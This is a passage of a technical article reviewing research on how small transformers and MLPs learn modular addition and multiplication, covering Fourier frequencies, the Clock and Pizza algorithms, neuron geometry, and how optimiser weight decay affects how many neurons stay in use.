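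where ln is the natural logarithm. For even odds and a share of about 16%, the condition reduces to m > ln p. At p = 113 that means five frequencies, and at p near a million it means only 14.

The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus p because a wrong answer scores nearly as high as the right one only if the wave at *every* frequency returns close to its starting point. Each extra frequency makes this coincidence several times less likely, while there are only p − 1 wrong answers. Doubling the modulus roughly doubles the number of wrong answers, and less than one extra frequency, on average, is enough to compensate.

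The derivation is partly heuristic, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate near the peak but exaggerates the gap further away. But their experiments support the slow growth. They trained transformers at moduli up to 4,013 and MLPs up to 4,999, and the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. A few networks settled on a single frequency, but only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched.

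A theorem by Morwani and colleagues (2023) seems to suggest the opposite. They proved that the two-layer network with the largest possible margin uses every frequency. Li and colleagues, who extend the result to sums of more than two terms, explain that it assumes neurons that square their input, weights with a fixed total size, and a margin defined as the smallest over the whole addition table. Minimising the usual training loss leads to this solution if the loss includes a vanishingly small penalty on the size of the weights and training reaches the global minimum.

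The two results are compatible, since about log p frequencies give a respectable margin and using all of them gives the largest. Neither result predicts how many frequencies a trained network will use, because training may not find the best weights and the theorem's penalty is not ordinary weight decay. For addition of two terms, the theorem penalises the sum of the cubed Euclidean norms of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas standard weight decay penalises the sum of the squared norms.

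### Why some networks stop at a handful

Trained networks fall into two groups, those that use only some of the available frequencies and those that use all of them. The standard model uses five of its 56 frequencies, while the two-layer network that He and colleagues trained at p = 23 uses all 11.

He et al. explain the full coverage as a lottery inside each neuron. A neuron's random starting weights contain a small wave at every frequency. Each wave has a starting size and a starting mismatch between its phase in the incoming weights and its phase in the outgoing weights. Large, well-matched waves grow faster, and their growth speeds up as they get larger, so one frequency soon dominates the neuron. If the starting weights are small, the neurons hardly affect one another early in training, so each neuron's lottery is separate.

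With enough neurons, every frequency will win at least one of them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that each frequency is equally likely to win a given neuron, for squaring neurons trained on the full table from a uniformly random start. The proof also keeps the length of each neuron's weights fixed while the frequencies compete, so no neuron's weights can shrink to zero.

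If each of the standard model's 512 neurons were independently assigned one of 56 frequencies at random, the chance of even one frequency going unused would be roughly 0.6%. The trained model leaves 51 unused, so something must cause its neurons to share the same few frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues found the same change in MLPs, which have no attention. They trained MLPs with 1,024 neurons at moduli from 59 to 66. When each neuron had its own separate weight for every input number, the networks learned all the frequencies, which number about half the modulus. When they added a trainable embedding or a second layer of neurons, the networks learned far fewer. They say they do not know why.

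The embedding offers a plausible explanation. All the neurons in such a network receive the numbers through the same embedding table, so a frequency that is weak in the table is weak for every neuron. Weight decay also penalises the table entries that each extra frequency requires. A frequency that is stronger early in training could then spread to many neurons at once, whereas in the plain MLP each neuron stores its own waves. This explanation fits the facts above, but it is a conjecture.

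He et al. compared networks with the same number of neurons and report that spreading the neurons over all frequencies, with evenly spread phases, gives the largest gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. Every neuron adds to the right answer's logit, but the more frequencies there are, the less any one wrong answer benefits. Their comparison is for two-layer MLPs, where an extra frequency takes up no space in a shared embedding, so the difference is not simply that one group has found a better solution.

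### How many neurons for each frequency

In Gromov's construction, each frequency needs many neurons so that the unwanted waves, which have random phases, largely cancel while the useful ones line up. N waves of height 1 add up to N if they line up, but typically to only about √(N/2) if their phases are random and independent. With 100 neurons, the useful waves add up to 100 and the unwanted ones to about 7. With 10,000 neurons, the totals are 10,000 and about 71. The interference never quite disappears, but its relative size halves each time the width quadruples.

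Cancelling waves with random phases takes more neurons than necessary. Gromov's trained networks reached high accuracy at smaller widths than his random construction because training had adjusted the phases. Choosing the phases deliberately reduces the required width further. Gromov and colleagues give conditions under which the terms that depend on a neuron's phase cancel exactly, again for squaring neurons. Three neurons at each frequency, with phases a sixth of a turn apart, meet these conditions, for a total of 168 neurons at p = 113.

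The resulting network gives the right answer for every pair, but its logits also have unwanted peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at a + b. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the main peak is at 37 and the smaller ones are at 87 and 100. The smaller peaks appear because the network uses the same incoming weights for both numbers, so the unwanted waves cannot all cancel.

The maximum-margin network has separate weights for the two numbers, and all its wrong answers tie. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficient width for adding k numbers is

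2^(2k−1) × (p − 1)/2

For two numbers and p = 113, this is 8 × 56 = 448 neurons, or eight for each frequency. The neurons must raise their input to the power k, so for two numbers they square it. The theorem also concerns reaching the largest margin under the penalty described above, which is a much stronger requirement than getting the answers right. Li and colleagues note that their bound may not be the tightest. The standard model has more neurons than the bound, 512, but they are ReLU neurons behind attention heads, and they don't cover all 56 frequencies.

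The required width rises steeply with the number of terms. At p = 113, the formula gives 1,792 neurons for three terms and 7,168 for four. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends Gromov's random phases to many terms and also finds exponential growth. Raising a sum of k waves to the power k produces unwanted products, whose number grows exponentially with k, and the extra neurons have to cancel them.

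Gromov reports that his weights for squaring neurons also work with ReLU, but need more neurons to reach 100% accuracy. He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with a square, without retraining, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used a cube instead, accuracy fell to 3.6%, which is no better than guessing. Their explanation is that, when the phases are evenly spread, only the even part of the neuron's response (the part that is the same for x and −x) contributes to the answer. These results are good evidence that the theory for squaring neurons carries over to ReLU MLPs. It is less certain that the theory applies to the standard model, because its attention heads multiply some of the waves before the neurons act.

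### Unused, duplicate and margin-only parts

How much one can remove from a trained network depends on what "remove without harm" means, so counting the removable parts may not be more direct than comparing the network with a theorem. A part can be surplus for three different reasons.

An *unused* part of a network contributes almost nothing to the logits. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* shows how weight decay can produce such parts in a wide two-layer MLP. Whether a neuron's waves grow fast enough to overcome the decay depends on its random initialisation. In the experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero while a few grew, each dominated by one frequency. McCracken and colleagues discard dead neurons before their analysis, defining them as neurons whose input does not exceed 0.01 on any example.

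A part is a *duplicate* if another part could take over its function. The clearest case is a pair of neurons with identical incoming weights. Deleting either neuron and adding its outgoing weights to the other's would not change any logit. Most of the extra neurons in Gromov's networks share a frequency but have different phases, so they are not duplicates in this strict sense. Deleting one makes the cancellation slightly worse, but fewer neurons with better-chosen phases may be able to replace the whole group.

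A *margin-only* part changes the logits but not which answer has the highest logit. Two examples are frequency 52 in the idealised sum of five waves and the standard model's direct path from the residual stream to the logits.

Deleting a part does not always show which kind it is. If the logits do not change, the part was unused, at least on the inputs tested. If the margin falls but the answers stay the same, the part may be margin-only, or it may be a duplicate of another part whose outgoing weights have not been adjusted to compensate. Telling these apart requires adjusting the remaining weights and checking whether the original logits return.

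Whether a frequency is margin-only can also depend on which others remain. By the rotation formula, any four of the five key frequencies are margin-only, because the remaining one still ranks the right answer first, but at least one is needed. A real network also tolerates the loss of fewer frequencies than the formula suggests. Rangamani's recurrent network lost a good deal of accuracy once three of its six frequencies were removed.

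For this reason, tests that remove several parts together are more informative than tests that remove one part at a time. *Grokking Can Be Steered* applies such a test to networks trained on addition modulo 31. It ranks the input frequencies by their power in the first layer's weights, then keeps or removes the top few. It repeats the test with randomly drawn frequencies as a control, because if losing any set of frequencies affected the network equally, there would be no reason to think the top-ranked ones were special.

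## Whether architecture and width change the algorithm

In the standard model, the attention heads help to multiply the waves for a and b, because the weight a head gives to each position depends on the input. Heads that always weight the two positions equally cannot multiply this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two designs on addition modulo 59, using one-layer transformers with 128 numbers at each position, four heads and 512 neurons, trained on 80% of the addition table. One network had ordinary learned attention. The other had every attention weight fixed at 1, so its heads could only add up their inputs.

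Both networks embedded the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the network with learned attention uses the rotation algorithm, or Clock, while the network with constant attention uses a different one, Pizza.

### From midpoints to answers

The Pizza algorithm also starts with a and b as points on a circle, at angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/59. It then takes the midpoint between them, which requires only addition:

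½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket on the right gives a direction at half the angle of a + b, and the factor in front sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line. The regions nearest to each line are thin, opposite slices of the disc, which gave the algorithm its name.

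The factor can be negative, so a midpoint may fall on either side of the centre, and the network has to treat both ends of a line alike. Absolute values achieve this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, and t stands for w(a + b)/2, then

|x| − |y| = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|)

The last bracket is close to cos 2t, with an error of at most 0.17. Since 2t = w(a + b), the network now has an approximate cosine of the full angle. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine. The network then scores each candidate c as in the rotation algorithm, and the result is

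logit for c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This score differs from the rotation algorithm's only by the factor in front. Trained networks use more neurons than the derivation needs. In one MLP that adds the two embeddings, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons for a single circle, and the weighted sum of their outputs closely followed a pure wave at twice the half-angle.

### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

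The Pizza algorithm fails when a and b lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the dial, but their sums are 8 and 10, so the midpoint does not determine the answer.

With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. At frequency 17 modulo 59, the factor for two numbers that are 26 apart is only 0.027. The sums 30 + 4 and 17 + 17 have the same answer, but at this frequency 30 + 4 produces less than 3% as much signal as 17 + 17.

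Other frequencies compensate for this. The main circles in the constant-attention network have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For numbers 26 apart, the factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. By the formula, the three factors add up to at least 0.90 for every difference between a and b, compared with 3 when a = b. Every pair therefore has a usable signal, but for some pairs it is less than a third of the maximum.

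Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only selected circles in the embedding. With one circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. A footnote gives 99.7% for what appear to be the same three circles, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The learned-attention network reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between a and b.

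The constant-attention network also contained a second, weaker remedy. Each main circle had an accompanying circle at twice its frequency, where the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)) · (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)))

This midpoint is already at the full angle, so the network needs no absolute value. It reads the point with its sign reversed, which adds −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logit for c. For nearly opposite numbers, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra term raises the right answer's logit most where the main circle fails. When a = b, the term lowers the right answer's logit, but the main circle's signal is strong enough to outweigh this.

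By the end of training, removing these extra circles lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In another network, 600 epochs into training, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the circles form early to cover the weak pairs and that weight decay later reduces their role. The doubled frequency that Yip and colleagues found in individual neurons strengthens the same pairs.

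### Two measures for telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify hundreds of networks automatically. One, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients, where 1 means they point the same way. A network that adds the embeddings before doing anything else must score 1, because a small change to either embedding has the same effect. Multiplication generally breaks this symmetry, because the effect of changing one embedding then depends on the other.

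*Distance irrelevance* measures whether the right answer's logit depends on a − b:

average spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b ÷ its spread over all pairs

In the Pizza algorithm, pairs with the same difference have similar correct logits, so the distance irrelevance ratio is low. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 as typical of the Clock, but they use 0.6 as the cut-off when mapping the boundary between them. Their constant-attention network had a gradient symmetricity of 99.4% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33.4% and 0.85 for the learned-attention network.

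They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained just over 99% of the variance and the rotation formula about 75%. The 75% fit is poor evidence for rotation, because each formula explains about 81% (8/π²) of the other's variance.

### Attention, width and depth

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between the two extremes. They replaced each head's attention weights M with

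αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a table of ones and α, the attention rate, runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (learned attention). At width 128, networks with low attention rates mostly looked like the Pizza on both measures and networks with high rates like the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them.

The changeover also depended on width. Across widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate before the Clock replaced the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight remains a single number. If so, a wide enough network should use the Pizza even with fully learned attention. They found one such network at width 1,024, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156, but only "after several tries". This shows that the combination is possible but is little evidence of how common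 it is.

These results cover a minority of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained, because they kept only those that reached 100% validation accuracy and whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles. Among the one-layer networks plotted, all with full accuracy, 34% passed the circle test. With two, three and four layers, the share was 10%, 12% and 6%, so the map of Clocks and Pizzas covers fewer of the deeper networks. Some of the networks that failed the test placed the numbers along a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues leave these cases for later work.

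A single network can also run several procedures in parallel. The constant-attention network ran a separate Pizza on each main circle and added the scores. Zhong and colleagues propose that networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, which would explain why these networks gave intermediate measurements. The mixture can also change during training. In one run with learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded.

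Like attention, the way a network combines its two inputs affects what it learns. MLPs with one hidden layer had much higher distance irrelevance, and more often had non-circular embeddings, when the embeddings of a and b were concatenated than when they were added. *Grokking Can Be Steered* likewise reports no sign of the Pizza algorithm in its MLPs, which receive a and b concatenated, under any of the training rules that led to grokking.

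### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues accept that these circuits differ in detail but argue that they all carry out one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets have only one number in common in that range.

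A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem does not apply directly. McCracken and colleagues replace its exact cosets with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that sit next to each other on the circle for one frequency. At frequency 17 modulo 59, the nearest neighbours of 20 are 13 and 27, then 6 and 34, because a step of 7 moves the wave by 17 × 7 = 119 places, which is two full turns and one place. A neuron tuned to that frequency is active over an arc of the circle, so it responds to a group of neighbours. The right answer has different neighbours at other frequencies, and it is the only number in all the groups.

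McCracken and colleagues base their evidence on a simple model of a neuron that generalises Gromov's. The neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, and its output phase is the sum of their phases. Across many training settings, they replaced the neurons of trained MLPs with fitted waves of this form, and test accuracy stayed at 100%. The model also fitted first-layer neurons in transformers well, under both constant and learned attention. Fitting later layers also required waves in a + b. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found the same phase rule in ReLU MLPs, although their input weights were closer to square waves than to smooth ones.

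Width also had an effect here. As the layers grew wider, neurons with a noticeable second frequency became rarer, and a single frequency described the neurons better. By this measure, extra width makes the neurons more alike, whereas in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues it shifts the boundary between two algorithms.

### The shape of a group of neurons

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention build equivalent representations, and that the Clock algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise in practice.

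They study all the neurons of one frequency together. For every neuron, they tabulate the input to its ReLU over all 59 × 59 pairs (a, b) and use a Fourier transform to identify its main frequency. They then stack the tables of all neurons with the same main frequency. If there are 80 such neurons, each pair becomes a point in 80 dimensions, and the 3,481 points form a shape.

Under the simple neuron model, the phases determine this shape. When a neuron has the same phase φ for both numbers, its input is

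cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two quantities, twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the points lie on a flat disc however many neurons there are. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons need four quantities, the cosine and sine of each angle, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The disc is a projection of this torus.

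Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first applied this to the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues released. For the frequency they examined, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in both, and the points formed a disc. In an MLP with concatenated inputs, the points formed a torus, and four dimensions each accounted for about a quarter of the variance.

They then trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs clustered around a = b, as expected if the phases are equal. The maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions, was about 0.03 between constant and learned attention, compared with 0.17 or more between either of them and the concatenating MLP.

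For networks with up to three layers, the holes in each shape were counted, because stretching a shape does not change that number. A disc has no loop, a circle has one and a torus has two. Both kinds of transformer usually started with a disc and moved towards a circle in later layers. But the software had trouble detecting small holes and classified some circles as discs.

### A dispute about facts or about definitions

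Zhong and colleagues mostly disagree with McCracken and colleagues about how much detail defines an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search procedure that two programmers implement with different data structures, and they accept that Pizza and Clock circuits may compute their features very differently. Zhong and colleagues treat averaging two points and multiplying their waves as different algorithms, even if both end by combining several frequencies. The broader definition used by McCracken and colleagues still excludes some solutions, including a lookup table and the three-neuron subtraction network described earlier.

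The claim about equivalent representations does involve a factual disagreement. The table below compares the measurements. Its last three rows come from the two example networks of Zhong and colleagues.

| Property | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frequencies | Several, each narrowing down the answer | The same |
| Input to the neurons at one frequency | Disc | Disc, with extra product terms in some neurons |
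| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with one circle | Zero at some values of a − b | Independent of a − b |

The two sides predict different inputs to the neurons in a network with learned attention. If attention has already multiplied the waves, as in the Clock, all pairs with the same sum should land on one point of a circle, and pairs of nearly opposite numbers should activate the neurons as strongly as any others. If the neurons instead receive points spread over a disc, pairs of nearly opposite numbers should lie close to its centre and barely activate them. The released Clock network matched the second prediction, which is good evidence that its neurons do most of the multiplying.

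This does not establish that the Clock never occurs, because the theorem of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assumes that a neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which already excludes the Clock's products. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well real neurons fit that assumption. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe neurons in learned-attention networks that also contain a wave in a + b, and they call attention a weak non-linearity. The older measures also still separate the two architectures. The discrepancy between the architectures is 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance, although the distributions overlap and neither measure classifies every network correctly.

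A small product term could change the answers for some pairs. At frequency 17, the disc's signal is only 0.027 for numbers 26 apart, compared with a typical signal of about 0.7 over all pairs. A product term with 1% of the disc's variance would have a typical size of 0.07, enough to outweigh the disc for those pairs. So even if the disc has 99% of the variance, attention could still determine the answers that the Pizza gets wrong.

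One could test this by deleting everything except the disc from the neurons' inputs, keeping a single circle, and measuring accuracy on pairs of nearly opposite numbers. If accuracy collapsed on those pairs, the product terms would be necessary. Measuring the whole network's accuracy is a weaker test, because other frequencies can compensate for a weak one. The evidence so far suggests that changing the attention alters how the network combines a and b at each frequency, at least for some pairs, but that the network still relies on a few frequencies.

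### Multiplication and other operations

Changing the operation seemed at first to have a larger effect than changing the architecture. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. For addition, the embedding had power at a few frequencies. For multiplication, the embedding used all frequencies about equally, with cosines stronger than sines, and the weights from the neurons to the answers showed the same pattern. Subtraction had a sparse embedding like addition's, but its weights from the neurons to the answers were asymmetric.

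As with the modulus of 113, the difference comes from the choice of waves, because multiplying numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every nonzero number:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The discrete logarithm of a number is its exponent in this table. Multiplying 4 by 5 means adding their exponents, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. Exponents wrap around at 6 because 3⁶ = 1 modulo 7, so 9 becomes 3, which is the exponent of 6. This is correct because 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. In general, relabelling each nonzero number by its exponent turns the multiplication table modulo p into the addition table modulo p − 1. A network can do this relabelling in its embedding without extra computation. Zero has no exponent, so a network trained on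 the full multiplication table has to handle it separately.

In the network that *The Discrete-Log Clock* trained modulo 113, with zero left out, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their power at one exponent frequency, while none did when measured with ordinary waves. The network's four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 alternates between 1 and −1, so it separates even exponents from odd ones, which is an exact split into cosets.

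A classical result on Gauss sums explains the flat spectrum that Furuta and colleagues saw. The cosine and sine of a single exponent frequency together have exactly equal power at all the ordinary frequencies. Exponent frequencies may also explain the preference for cosines. Waves with an even exponent frequency have the same value at a and −a, so their ordinary transform contains only cosines, while odd ones contain only sines. Networks would therefore favour cosines if they relied mainly on even exponent frequencies, but it is a conjecture that Furuta and colleagues' networks did so.

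Their transfer experiments also fit this explanation. They froze the attention and neurons of a network trained on addition, then trained a new embedding and unembedding on multiplication. The frozen parts helped the network generalise, and transfer from multiplication to addition worked too. Frozen embeddings did not transfer between the two operations. If both networks add angles, only the lookup tables that convert between numbers and angles should need to change. But the method is an imperfect test of shared algorithms, because the frozen parts of a subtraction network did not help even with subtraction.

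*The Discrete-Log Clock* found the mechanism at ten primes, but at p = 113 it appeared in only about 80% of training runs with different random initialisations, which leaves open what the other networks learned. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* provides some independent support, as it found periodic neurons in MLPs trained on multiplication, similar to those in its hand-built solution.

Relabelling helps only when an operation has a suitable structure. The expression ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so it is multiplication with every number shifted by one, and Furuta and colleagues found that its spectrum was close to that of multiplication. For a² + ab + b², which does not factor over the integers, their networks needed 80% of the table to generalise and had no sparse embedding. For a³ + ab² + b, they did not generalise even with 90%.

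## How many neurons carry the computation

Changing a network's attention, or the operation it learns, can affect how it combines two numbers, while changing the training rule can alter how many neurons carry out much the same method. Pascal Sager and colleagues measured the training rule's effect in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, mainly in MLPs. They kept the task, data and starting weights fixed, and varied how training turns errors into weight changes.

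### The networks and the training rule

Their main task is addition modulo 31, which has 961 pairs. They trained on about 577 pairs and held out the other 40%. The network is an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons each and separate incoming weights for the two numbers. These sizes give about 90,000 parameters, or 156 per training example, compared with 59 in the standard model. The neuron counts below are for the first hidden layer.

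The reference training rule uses the optimiser Adam, with a learning rate and a weight decay of 0.001. Adam adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The decay is *coupled*, meaning Adam adds it to the gradient before computing the step. AdamW, which Nanda and colleagues used for the standard model, applies the decay separately. This difference greatly affects how many neurons stay in use.

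### Counting neurons by their outgoing weights

A neuron with tiny outgoing weights can hardly affect the answer, whatever it computes. Sager and colleagues therefore take the norm (overall size) of each neuron's outgoing weights and measure how evenly these norms are spread. If the norms are a₁ to aₙ,

effective neuron count = (a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

The participation ratio is the effective count divided by n, the number of neurons in the layer. Four neurons with norms 3, 3, 1 and 1 have an effective count of 8²/20 = 3.2 and a participation ratio of 0.8. The count would be 4 if all four norms were equal, and 2 if the two small ones were zero.

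Under the reference rule, the layer has about 154 effective neurons out of 256, a participation ratio of 0.60. This effective count is lower than the number of neurons in use. About 84 are nearly unused, with a norm below a tenth of the layer's average, and the other 172 share the outgoing weight fairly evenly, with a participation ratio of 0.89 among themselves.

Outgoing norms don't measure how active a neuron is. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged but reduces the neuron's outgoing norm to a tenth. Sager and colleagues therefore multiplied each norm by the neuron's average activation, which cancels out such rescaling. They also removed each neuron in turn and measured the average change in the correct answer's logit. They applied the same formula to both sets of numbers.

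### Equal gradients for every neuron

Neurons differ widely in the size of their gradients, taken over all their incoming weights. Sager and colleagues stretched or shrank every first-layer neuron's gradient to the layer's average size at each step, without changing its direction, and then passed it to Adam. They call this credit equalisation. The table gives effective neurons out of 256, converted from the published participation ratios:

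| Measure | Reference | Equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing norm | 154 | 254 |
| Outgoing norm × average activation | 88 | 208 |
| Effect of removing the neuron | 108 | 205 |

The change is roughly the same size on all three measures, but the two that account for activity give lower counts for both networks. The figure of 254 therefore overstates how evenly the computation is spread across the equalised network's neurons.

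Training loss and margin stayed within a few per cent of the reference values. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, which is about eight more errors among the 384 held-out pairs. At a width of 2,048 neurons, both networks reached 99.8%.

The gap between the two rules grows with the width of the layer:

| Neurons in the layer | Effective, reference | Effective, equalised |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 31 |
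| 128 | 101 | 127 |
| 512 | 205 | 509 |
| 2,048 | 332 | 2,046 |

A reference network 64 times as wide uses only 11 times as many effective neurons, so most of the extra width goes unused. Under equalisation, the network spreads its outgoing weight over whatever width it has. The effective count differs between rows even though the task is the same, so neither 332 nor 2,046 is the number of neurons that addition modulo 31 requires. Pruning can also leave a working network with far fewer neurons than the effective count, so the count is not an estimate of that number.

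### How similar the two computations are

Both networks use waves to add, and their strongest input frequencies matter more than randomly chosen ones. But the equalised network relies on more frequencies. When Sager and colleagues kept only the six strongest of the 15, the reference network answered 86% of the test pairs correctly and the equalised network 69%. With the ten strongest, the figures were 100% and 93%. Individual neurons became purer, however, with the average share of a neuron's power at its strongest frequency rising from 67% to 88%.

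Waves in a + b − c explain 57% of the variance in the reference network's logits and 42% in the equalised network's, compared with 95% in the standard model. Sager and colleagues point out that the fitted waves alone classify every held-out pair correctly, but this is weak support because any sum of cosines of this form with positive weights puts the right answer first. A better argument is that the unexplained part of the reference network's logits differs a good deal between random starting points (the correlation is only 0.235), so there is little sign of a second method that the networks share. At width 2,048, the waves explain 66% of the variance for the reference network and 90% for the equalised network. Both rules clearly lead to the Fourier method, but in the narrower networks this method does not fully describe the output.

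*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi et al., 2025) likewise found that networks can learn similar features but encode them differently. The researchers trained MLPs with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113, multiplying the starting weights by different factors so that some networks grokked and others generalised without a long delay. In both groups, most neurons specialised in the sine and cosine of one frequency, but some of the networks without a long delay kept their accuracy with far fewer weights. This difference depended on the training settings and disappeared when the researchers raised the batch size from 64 examples to 200.

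### When neurons fall out of use

The reference network starts out using nearly all its neurons. In five runs, Sager and colleagues found a participation ratio of at least 0.997 when the network first fitted its training pairs, by epoch 100. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, the ratio had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67, and it changed by at most 0.05 afterwards. The network therefore stops using some of its neurons during the grokking delay, while it develops the solution that generalises. Extending training to 200,000 epochs left the ratio at about 0.6.

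Equalisation can bring these neurons back into use. When Sager and colleagues switched it on in a reference network that had already grokked, the participation ratio passed 0.95 within 300 epochs and test accuracy stayed above 98%. The opposite switch was much slower. After 30,000 epochs under the reference rule, an equalised network's participation ratio had fallen to 0.67 and was still declining.

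### Why small gradients leave neurons unused

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size. A weight with a small but steady gradient therefore takes steps about as large as any other, roughly equal to the learning rate. With coupled decay, Adam applies this rescaling to the sum

gradient + λ × weight

where λ is the decay setting. Suppose a weight is 0.1, so that with λ = 0.001 the decay term is 0.0001. If the gradient is 0.01, decay makes up 1% of the sum and the step mostly reduces the loss. If the gradient is 0.000001, decay makes up 99% of the sum. Adam still enlarges the step to about 0.001, and nearly all of it goes into shrinking the weight. At that rate the weight would be close to zero after about 100 steps.

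AdamW rescales the gradient but not the weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same proportion. A small gradient therefore still produces a full-sized step without increasing the decay. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, after showing that coupled decay shrinks weights with typically large gradients by a smaller proportion than other weights. In *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*, Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) analysed ReLU units that are rarely active and found that Adam with coupled decay drives their weights towards zero faster than gradient descent with momentum does.

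A neuron's small disadvantage can also grow. The gradient of its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, so when the outgoing weights shrink, that gradient shrinks too. As the incoming weights then shrink, the neuron becomes less active, which reduces the gradient of its outgoing weights. Sager and colleagues broke this loop by keeping the unequal gradient sizes but assigning them to neurons at random at every step, and the participation ratio rose to 0.99. Unequal gradients therefore concentrate the circuit only if the same neurons keep getting the small ones.

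Equalisation changes two things at once, the size of each neuron's gradient and its ratio to the decay term. A further experiment separated them. In the table, s is the factor that would bring a neuron's gradient to the layer's average size:

| Gradient | Decay term | Effective neurons | Nearly unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 155 | 84 |
| Times s | Unchanged | 254 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Divided by s | 254 | 0 |
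| Times s | Times s | 147 | 92 |

Adjusting only the decay spreads the computation as well as equalising the gradients does, but equalising the gradients at the old ratio does not spread it. So under this training rule, a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large relative to the part of its update that does not come from the gradient.

The same condition explains why equalisation fails in one case. Layer normalisation rescales activations across a layer and then multiplies each neuron's activation by a trainable gain, which also decays. With layer normalisation added, the participation ratio was 0.37, and equalising the incoming gradients did not raise it. When Sager and colleagues instead adjusted the decay of the gains and the outgoing weights, the ratio rose to 0.997.

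Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) had already found, in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, that the type of decay strongly affects how many filters (the equivalent of neurons) stay active in image classifiers. With Adam and coupled decay, about 70% of the filters were inactive after training on a ten-class task, compared with 40% with separate decay at comparable accuracy. On a hundred-class task, the figures were 47% and 3%. They suggest that filters which respond to few images get few useful updates, while decay acts on them at every step.

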